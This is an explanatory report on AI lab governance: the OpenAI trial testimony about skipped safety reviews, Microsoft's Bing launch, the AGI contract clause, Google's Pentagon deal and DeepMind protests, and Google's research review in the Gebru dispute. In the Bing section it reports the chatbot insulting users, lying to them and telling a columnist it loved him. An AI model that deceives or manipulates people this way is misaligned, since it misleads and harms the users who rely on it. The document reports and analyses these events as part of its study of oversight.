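In video testimony about the directors' reliance on Altman for information, McCauley told the jury that the nonprofit's board existed to oversee the business beneath it and that its main way of doing so was in doubt. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). TechCrunch lists the Indian test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with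 the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also testified at the trial that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered no when asked whether he was telling the truth. The model appears to be GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, because Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing that model without a safety review and telling others that none was necessary.

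In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters describes the board as OpenAI's own, and so does TechCrunch, but Microsoft described it as joint. The reporters may have been using shorthand for a board that included OpenAI members, or OpenAI may have had an internal board with the same name. If it was the joint board, the allegation concerns a rule that OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft as well as one it had set for its own staff.

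David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofit organisations. He said a board could not accept a chief executive bypassing a safety review in this way, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events, so it is evidence of how a nonprofit should behave, not of what happened. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned at least $300,000.

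Most of these witnesses had a reason to favour one side. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, and Murati runs a company that competes with OpenAI. But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal, which makes it less likely that she was simply trying to hurt him. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Campbell, she agreed that the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, although this was only her "speculative opinion".

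The jury rejected the case because Musk had sued too late, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The verdict therefore does not establish whether Altman lied to Murati or whether anyone broke the board's rules. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### OpenAI's warning about the Bing chatbot

Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing in February 2023, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. Four months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's team had warned Microsoft before the launch to move slowly, because reducing the model's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. According to Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, users found within days that the chatbot could insult them, lie to them and sulk. In its best-known conversation,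 it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft told the British government that it had tested the model extensively with OpenAI and had run many more rounds of tests on the application itself, some with people using it as an ordinary customer might. The trouble came mostly in long conversations, and Microsoft soon limited each one to five turns. Warren reported that it took months to make long conversations possible again without an outburst.

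Microsoft was publicly testing the chatbot in India in November 2022, and users there had already complained of similar behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The date fits the GPT-4 test, although some of Microsoft's chat tests in the country used older models. Microsoft told Semafor that what it learned in India had helped with the new Bing. If so, either the complaints did not reach the people preparing the launch or those people considered them tolerable. A joint review that included the Indian complaints would have let OpenAI's staff show Microsoft something more specific than a general warning.

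OpenAI's warning was sensible, but Microsoft had reason to be somewhat suspicious of it. ChatGPT competed with the new Bing, so delaying Bing would have helped OpenAI commercially. OpenAI had also given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it started testing ChatGPT in public, just as Microsoft was beginning to build OpenAI's models into Bing. When competitors share a safety review, it can be hard to tell an honest objection from a self-interested one. It would help if the board had independent members, or if the companies agreed on a numerical standard before either had a launch date to protect.

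The warning is also less well documented than the Indian test, since most public information about it comes from one newspaper report. By June 2023, OpenAI had an interest in distancing itself from the chatbot's failures. A photograph published with *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) shows Altman's appearance at Microsoft on 7 February to discuss the new Bing. His staff may well have given the warning, but if Altman shared their doubts, he was still willing to promote the product. It is not known whether the Deployment Safety Board approved this launch. Microsoft wrote only that GPT-4 had gone through the board, and gave no date.

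### The clause on artificial general intelligence

The two companies also had to decide what would happen if OpenAI achieved its main goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. Under a clause in the resulting agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements.

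OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is workable as a description of a goal but difficult to use as a contract condition. As with DeepMind's agreement with Google, the parties could argue about whether a system qualified. They could also argue about how to count the jobs and how much each is worth.

Until October 2025, the contract let OpenAI alone decide whether it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. That threat gave OpenAI leverage even if OpenAI never carried it out, because Microsoft had to consider it in every negotiation.

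A 2023 agreement seems to have made it harder to declare AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, and the test protected Microsoft, which could expect to earn its full return before losing its rights. But the test had little to do with the charter's definition of AGI. A very profitable advertising system might pass, and a system that outperformed every scientist might fail if OpenAI gave it away. Because the test depended on whether the systems could generate the profits, the companies could still have disagreed about profit forecasts.

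In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and Microsoft obtained a change to the procedure for declaring AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would still make the declaration but that an independent expert panel would have to verify it. OpenAI could therefore delay the decision by saying nothing, but could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. Microsoft did not announce who would choose the experts, which matters for the same reason as who would choose the independent directors on DeepMind's proposed nine-member board. The panel would decide only whether a system was AGI, not whether it was safe to release.

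Six months later the companies amended their agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The table shows what a verified declaration would have changed under the October terms and what has applied since April.

| Microsoft's right | After a verified declaration, under the October 2025 terms | Since April 2026 |
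|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Continues through 2032, including models after AGI | Continues through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights to the technology | End | Microsoft no longer has them |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends | Continues through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to confidential research methods | Ends, or ends in 2030 if that comes first | Not covered in the announcement |

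The panel's decision could have changed how much revenue OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Suppose OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and pays Microsoft 20%, a proportion that TechCrunch has reported but neither company has confirmed. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, OpenAI would have kept an extra $10 billion in each of the next three years. With $30 billion depending on the experts' scientific opinion, both companies would have had good reason to argue over who sat on the panel.

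Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the clause was gone. They are right about the payments and the exclusive licence, but less clearly right about research methods. Microsoft's right to use those methods was due to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement mentions neither the methods nor the panel. Threatening to declare AGI now gives OpenAI little leverage, because Microsoft keeps the models through 2032 regardless. Under the October terms, that includes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

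### What a contract can enforce

OpenAI's directors did not owe their seats to Microsoft, and they could have responded to a breach by demanding an explanation, renegotiating or going to court. DeepMind lacked this protection after its sale. But OpenAI's directors could not act on a breach they had not heard of, and in 2022 they found out only because an employee mentioned it to McCauley. A contract between the companies would have been more useful to them if it had required Microsoft to report any unreviewed test directly to OpenAI's board.

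Courts are best at enforcing terms about money and property. If OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft's share of its revenue, a judge could calculate the debt. Farrow and Marantz describe another strong term, which let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. A merger takes months and needs lawyers, so Microsoft would almost certainly have learned of one in time to stop it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, discovered this term as the deal was closing. He had asked Altman to preserve the charter's promise that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. In their account, Altman denied that the merger term existed, and Amodei read it aloud and finally made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman does not remember this.

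A missed safety review is much harder to take to court. OpenAI could have asked a judge to stop the Indian test, but only if it had acted quickly and could show that a contract required the review. The companies have not published the board's terms, so the board may have rested on an understanding between executives. After the test, OpenAI would have struggled to prove a financial loss. Bing's users in India were the most exposed to the risk, but they had no part in the agreement and did not know they were using GPT-4.

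OpenAI also had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel with Microsoft. It relied on Microsoft's cloud for all the computing power behind its research and products, and in January 2023 Microsoft extended the partnership with an investment of reportedly about $10 billion. No direct evidence shows that Altman kept quiet about the test for these reasons, but silence would have been convenient for an executive negotiating such a deal.

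Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too, which limits how it can act. Before the April amendment, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute a deal between OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, but it took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. A lawsuit might have damaged one of its largest customers. Infobae reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of the total. At the end of that quarter, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for business already done, which does not count as additional revenue. The companies settled by amending the contract. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for payments that would continue even if AGI were declared.

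A supplier with less to lose can enforce its terms by threatening to cut off supply. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX now owns and calls Grok Build, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It proposed a cutoff date of 12 November. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI could hardly have made the same threat to Microsoft in 2022, because Microsoft already had GPT-4 and ran the computers OpenAI needed to train GPT-4's successor.

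## Who decides what a model may be used for: Google and military work

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX was about what a customer may do with a model after paying for it. A *use restriction* is a contract term that forbids certain uses, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Unlike a safety review, which examines the model, it covers the customer's purpose.

A model can pass every safety test, and its owner can still sell it for a purpose that its makers reject. Suppose a lab trains a model to recognise lorries in aerial photographs with 99% accuracy. A relief agency could use it to find drivers stranded by a flood, and an air force could use it to choose what to bomb. The test results are the same for both customers, so the lab could not decide from the safety review which sale to refuse.

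When a lab has a corporate parent, the parent usually signs the contracts. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, but Google sells them to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Many of the lab's researchers thought earlier promises had settled the question of weapons.

### From a promise to a list

Hassabis has said that the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the lab over Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, cites this statement in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as evidence that Google broke its word. Turner is a party to the dispute, but the description of the promise comes from Hassabis.

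The promise was so broad that even a tool that translated letters for an army clerk would have broken it. Its weak point was the phrase "coming out of DeepMind". In 2014 DeepMind was a small London company, and it was fairly clear which technology was its own. After the 2023 merger with Google Brain, Gemini drew on the work of both labs, and a lawyer could argue over how much of it the promise covered. Enforcement was as weak as it was for the ethics board, because Google controlled the company it had made the promise to.

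In 2018 DeepMind and its founders signed a public pledge not to take part in, or "support", the making, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. The pledge was narrower than the 2014 promise because it allowed military logistics and drones under a pilot's control. The word "support" made the pledge harder to interpret. If an engineer improves Gemini's ability to recognise objects and an army later uses Gemini to build an autonomous weapon, the engineer may be supporting that weapon, or may be no more responsible for it than the people who make its batteries. Signatories who broke the pledge would risk their reputations, but the pledge gave nobody a right to sue them, and a subsidiary's pledge does not bind its parent.

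Google made its own commitment that year, after its staff revolted over its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google then published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to pursue AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that year, partly because of the principles.

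The list applied to the whole of Google, and employees could see in advance which projects the company would turn down. But it suited purpose-built systems better than general ones. A missile's guidance system has an obvious principal purpose, whereas Gemini's is to answer questions, write text and produce code for a very large number of people, even if an army also uses it to rank targets. The word "implementation" in the list might have covered such a use, but Google could have argued otherwise. So the 2018 list might not have ruled out the 2026 agreement, although the agreement's opponents could have cited it.

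### Weighing replaces the list

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI Principles, which omitted the earlier prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. In a later interview he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks the post and the remark cannot both be true. Hassabis may have meant that Google had kept its values and changed only how it applied them, but that change was what mattered to an employee who wanted to know whether Google would build a weapon.

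According to Turner, Google now considers whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He objects that a company should commit to a principle before it knows how attractive the exception will be. This is a good argument for a list of banned uses, but such a list can also exclude the wrong things. A ban on weapons might rule out a system that shoots down missiles over a city, even though it mostly protects people. A reviewer who weighs benefits against harms can approve the missile defence and reject an autonomous drone.

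The drawback of this flexibility is that the answer depends on who does the weighing. When the list applied, an engineer who objected to an autonomous drone could cite a sentence in it, and a manager could not reply that the contract was valuable. The manager can now reply that the drone will save soldiers' lives and that a competitor would build a less reliable one. Both points may be true, but the people who judge them work for the company that would be paid.

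### What Google agreed to in April 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing any lawful use. OpenAI and xAI accepted. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. On 27 April Google amended an existing contract to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The military uses such networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting, as Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) explained.

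The full contract is classified. Most published accounts of its terms rely on a single report by The Information, so their consistency adds little evidence that they are accurate. The main point has been confirmed separately. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited its own source for the phrase "all lawful use", and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

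The contract reportedly says Google's technology is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and "should not be used for" either without "appropriate human oversight and control". Another clause, quoted in Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, does not give Google "any right to control or veto" the government's decisions about how to use the technology. Experts told Nolan that the wording on surveillance and weapons places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

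Lawyers usually create a duty with "shall" or "must". "Should" normally expresses an expectation, and a customer who fails to meet it has not broken the contract. If an officer asked Gemini to propose 40 targets and approved them all in 20 minutes, or 30 seconds each, Google could complain that this was reckless. The Pentagon could reply that the attacks were lawful, that 30 seconds was appropriate oversight, and that Google has no veto.

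A binding prohibition might state that the department "shall not" use the model to select targets unless an officer has examined the evidence for each one. It would also define what the officer must examine and let Google suspend the service after a breach. Changing "should" to "shall" would not be enough, because the parties could still disagree about what "appropriate" means.

The law is therefore the main limit on how the Pentagon uses Gemini. It prohibits a great deal, including deliberate attacks on civilians, but it has gaps. Several American laws restrict surveillance of citizens, yet legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. With a model, an agency can profile a whole city, which human analysts could not do at a day per person, and the same purchase of data then amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Congress could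 close this gap, but Axios reported in April that it was far from passing any limits on military AI.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, reads Google's terms as requiring the company to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other parts might undermine the guarantee.

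This clause can undo part of a safety review. Google's reviewers may approve a Gemini model because a filter stops it from helping with cyberattacks. If Google then switches off the filter at a military unit's request, the unit will be using a version that the reviewers might have rejected. The military may have good reasons to use that version, since defending a network sometimes requires attacking it in tests. But somebody should assess the unfiltered model first, and it is unclear whether Google has promised its reviewers the chance to do so.

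### The case for signing

Google defended the agreement, telling the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026) that it was proud to be among the companies supporting national security. A spokesperson also said Google remained committed to the view that AI "should not" be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also uses the phrase "should not".

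Google's best argument is that democratic governments need this technology. If an authoritarian state uses AI to plan attacks and a democracy's army cannot, the democracy may lose a war or fail to deter one. Turner reports that Hassabis defended the company's position by saying it had to work with governments to ensure that democratic values prevailed. Another argument is accountability. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army but not Sundar Pichai, so it would be strange for him to approve or forbid individual military operations.

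Turner calls this a false choice, because Google could sell the Pentagon a model for missile defence and still exclude autonomous weapons. He is right in general, and a company that declines to sell something is not overruling anyone. But the Pentagon had just rejected restrictions of this kind from Anthropic, so in April Google probably had to choose between accepting the Pentagon's terms, perhaps with small changes, and not supplying the classified networks at all. If Google had declined, the Pentagon could still have used models from OpenAI and xAI.

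Google also had commercial reasons to sign. Reuters put the value of the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies at up to $200 million each, a small amount for Alphabet. Refusing could have cost far more. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Google sells cloud services to many companies that also work for the military. This explains why a company might sign an agreement it disliked, but doesn't show that the agreement was right.

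In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop swarms of voice-controlled autonomous drones. Bloomberg reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Google lost less than it would have by cancelling a signed contract, because it gave up only a chance at a prize. Still, the withdrawal is good evidence that the review has some power, and that weighing benefits against harms can lead Google to refuse weapons work even without the old list.

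### Can Google weigh harms it does not hear about?

The reviewers of the drone competition knew what the Pentagon wanted to build, but to review the classified agreement they would have had to judge every lawful purpose a government might have.

Suppose the reviewers expected 98% of requests to involve translation, maintenance and document summaries, and 2% to involve targeting, and decided that the benefits outweighed the harms. If a war then raised the share for targeting to 10% and the total number of requests stayed the same, the military would be using Gemini for targeting five times as often as the reviewers assumed. With an ordinary customer, Google might notice the change from its records or from complaints, but on a classified network it may never find out. Turner guesses that the military runs Gemini on its own isolated servers, which send nothing back to Google.

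Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI Principles, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google can certainly review a contract before signing it, but it may not be able to review what happens afterwards, when most of the harm would occur.

Other suppliers are in a similar position. A company that sells lorries to an army does not track each one, and relies on military lawyers, inspectors, courts and the legislature to deal with abuses. Google could reasonably do the same, but it would then be trusting the government to weigh the harms, and could not also offer its own weighing as a safeguard. Gemini also changes more than a lorry does, because Google keeps replacing it with more capable models. Within months, Google may replace a version that can summarise intelligence reports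 with one that can plan an operation. Its reviewers would then have to reconsider the agreement without knowing how the military had used the earlier version.

The Pentagon could reduce this problem without publishing secrets. For example, it could give a few Google employees with security clearances a quarterly count of requests by type and tell them about serious errors. These employees could not discuss the details with colleagues, and without a veto they could do little more than recommend that Google let the contract expire, but they would have evidence on which to base that recommendation. No published account of the agreement mentions such reports.

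### The letters of 2024 and 2026

Some DeepMind staff had objected to military customers before the Pentagon agreement. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military organisations' access to DeepMind's technology and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. Google already had a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus, and that spring it had fired American employees who protested against the contract. When Time magazine revealed the letter in August, signatories said they had received no meaningful response. Google removed the list of excluded applications less than six months later.

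The 2026 letter was larger and urged Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* counted more than 560 signatures when the employees published it on 27 April. Other reports gave more than 580 or more than 600, which is compatible because people kept signing after publication. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that the total had reached about 1,000, but this is less certain, since other reports that week still gave a figure just above 600. The researcher may have been thinking of a different letter, against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reported that it had attracted nearly 1,000 signatures from Google and OpenAI employees in March.

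Google amended its contract on the day the letter appeared, so the signatures could hardly have influenced the decision. The organisers may not have known how little time they had, because Google had not told its staff about the negotiations. After the news broke, the company circulated a memo saying it "proudly" worked with the military. The DeepMind researcher said the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement and that many colleagues had still not heard of it.

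The protesters had won in 2018, but conditions had since changed. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs across the industry had made workers more cautious. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without seeming to defy the government, but by 2026 Anthropic's experience had shown how refusing might harm a company.

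### Turner's campaign

Turner tried to influence a few people whom Google could not easily replace. He thought the company could tolerate losing 100 ordinary engineers but not Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist and one of Gemini's leaders. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge. According to Turner, about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose an agreement without restrictions, and Turner persuaded him to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

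The New York Times reported in March that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which they remembered for abandoning Maven. The doubts did not prevent an agreement, which Google signed about six weeks later.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a plan for an internal review body. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues looked at it, but Turner says the senior staff never answered him. He learned of the agreement from a group chat at 11:45 one night, and left the lab on 9 June without another job.

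Turner's account of his own conversations is valuable, and he had little to gain financially from resigning. His conclusions about other people are less reliable. He guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But Dean could have made the threat privately and failed. The Pentagon might have rejected any binding terms, as Turner thinks it would have rejected his own proposal, and Pichai might have preferred losing Dean to fighting the government. Dean left in August to start Discovery Loop, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon agreement.

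At least two more researchers left the lab in October over its military work: Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, and Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. Liguori said in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. She objected to the Pentagon agreement and to Project Nimbus, although neither was part of her job.

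Other employees may have kept quiet because some of the lab's British contracts forbade them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. British law already protects certain disclosures in the public interest, but an employee might not want to test that protection in court. Liguori and Kirsch made the clause public on 21 October, and on 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. Google has also removed the lifelong part from contracts for new employees. Because the clause gave researchers a reason not to speak publicly, the number of named critics of the Pentagon agreement probably understates the opposition.

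### The union drive in London

In April 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted to seek formal recognition, with 98% of those voting in favour. DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted, as Nolan (2026) noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, although some headlines stated that they had voted to unionise. The union members wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its commitment against weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

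DeepMind staff were also considering "research strikes" if Google did not respond, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They would keep coming to work but stop doing anything likely to improve Gemini significantly. This could hurt Google more than a petition, because the company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic over small differences in quality. It would also be hard for a manager to prove that staff were holding back, since research often fails to produce improvements even when everyone is trying.

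Google refused on 19 May to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the public body that mediates British labour disputes, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by 1 December both sides expected a ballot of about 1,200 London employees soon. The union will win if it gets a majority of the votes cast, so if 601 people voted, 301 votes would be enough, about a quarter of the staff. The organisers hope for a turnout above half, because Google could more easily dismiss a union that most employees had ignored.

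Winning the ballot would not give the union a say over Google's customers. In May the company described the request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It now argues that bargaining does not cover which contracts employees work on. The law seems to support this position. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) noted that British unions' formal influence is limited to matters such as working conditions. Google might still agree to discuss more than the law requires if it feared losing researchers it could not replace.

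The right to refuse a project may be the easiest demand for Google to accept, because it concerns an employee's own duties and leaves the Pentagon agreement in place. It would help an employee asked to adapt Gemini for a military unit. It would do much less for most of the lab's researchers, who have no separate military project to refuse because the Pentagon uses the same general-purpose models as other customers. For example, a researcher who makes Gemini better at reading maps for tourists may also make it better at reading them for an air force.

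## Research that criticises the company's own products: Google in 2020 and 2021

Researchers who have no say over who uses a model may still be able to publish what they find wrong with it, if the company approves the paper first. This internal approval is called *publication review*. Reviewers can object on four grounds: the paper may be poor science, damage the company's reputation, help competitors, or contain something dangerous to the public, such as a way to make a model design a toxin.

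One paper can raise all four objections. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase makes her company's chatbot reveal strangers' phone numbers in 12 of 200 attempts. A colleague thinks 200 attempts are too few and wants more. A product manager wants to cut a paragraph that describes how the company trained the chatbot. The security team wants a month to fix the flaw before anyone copies the trick. The head of communications fears bad headlines, and only a milder paper, or none, would satisfy him. If the researcher hears only that her paper "isn't ready", she can't tell whose objection she has to meet.

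Reputation is the hardest of these grounds to defend in public, so a company has a reason to present a reputational objection as a scientific one. The best-documented dispute of this kind took place at Google Brain in 2020 and 2021. Google Brain has since become part of Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research at the time, left in August 2026. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how Google reviews papers today, although press reports in 2025 described DeepMind as reluctant to publish results unfavourable to Gemini.

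### The "sensitive topics" review

In June 2020, according to three employees, Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its existing checks of its scientists' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. The Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin revealed the policy that December, drawing on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list covered dozens of subjects, including China, Israel, Covid-19, religion, the oil industry and self-driving vehicles. It also included content recommendation systems and studies of bias in Google's own services.

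On one of the internal pages, Google explained that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". This concern had some merit, since a lawyer may notice that a collection of faces breaks a privacy law the engineers have never heard of. But Google put research that might hurt the public on the same list as research that might embarrass the company, and sent both to the same public relations staff. Because the consultation came before the research, it could also end a project before there was a draft to compare with the published version.

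Dave and Dastin found three papers that authors had softened at the company's request. One was about recommendation systems, which YouTube uses to choose what to show people next. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors removed every reference to Google's products. In the draft, they had warned that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In another paper, the authors toned down a reference to Google Translate's mistakes.

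The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. In February 2021 one of the authors, Nicholas Carlini, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete references to Google's technology. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had found some legal terms used inaccurately. That is a plausible reason to remove "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it hardly explains why the lawyers replaced "concerns".

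Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so three softened papers are a small share. But journalists could document only those three, and researchers who expected trouble may have chosen other subjects.

### What Gebru and Bender argued

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about the risks of large language models. The paper had seven authors, five of them at Google. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier research and asked whether the models had become too big. They presented no new experiments.

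"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the large amounts of money and electricity needed to train large models. It argues that the people most exposed to climate change, such as the residents of the Maldives, are seldom the people whom English-language models serve. It cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

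They were also concerned about the training data. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in the United States 67% of those users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make such a bias worse. The developers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex, and so also excluded some of the places where gay and transgender people talk to each other online. Bender and her co-authors recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

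They also argued that readers mistake fluent text for understanding. In their view, a language model learns which words tend to occur together but has no access to their meaning, which readers supply out of habit. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot", *stochastic* meaning governed by probability. The mistake can have serious consequences, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The claim that language models understand nothing is still the most disputed part of the paper.

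Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru told Dean about the draft in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department. But Google was already using a language model called BERT in its search engine, so the draft criticised a technology that the company's main business had begun to rely on.

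### The order to withdraw the paper

Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later, according to Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*. The authors then sent it to a conference. In late November Megan Kacholia, the manager of Gebru's manager, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several team members by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls hearing that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable.

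Kacholia gave a document listing the paper's faults to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. According to Gebru's notes, the document contained no specific edits. It included complaints that the authors had treated some topics casually and painted too bleak a picture, and a claim that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Google later said that managers had been less open with Gebru because they feared she would spread the feedback around the company.

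Gebru sent back six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper. On 1 December she offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave once she had prepared her team. The same day she sent an email to an internal mailing list for women, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She described the review as silencing and told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

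Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed. Kacholia also objected to the email to the mailing list because she considered parts of it inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

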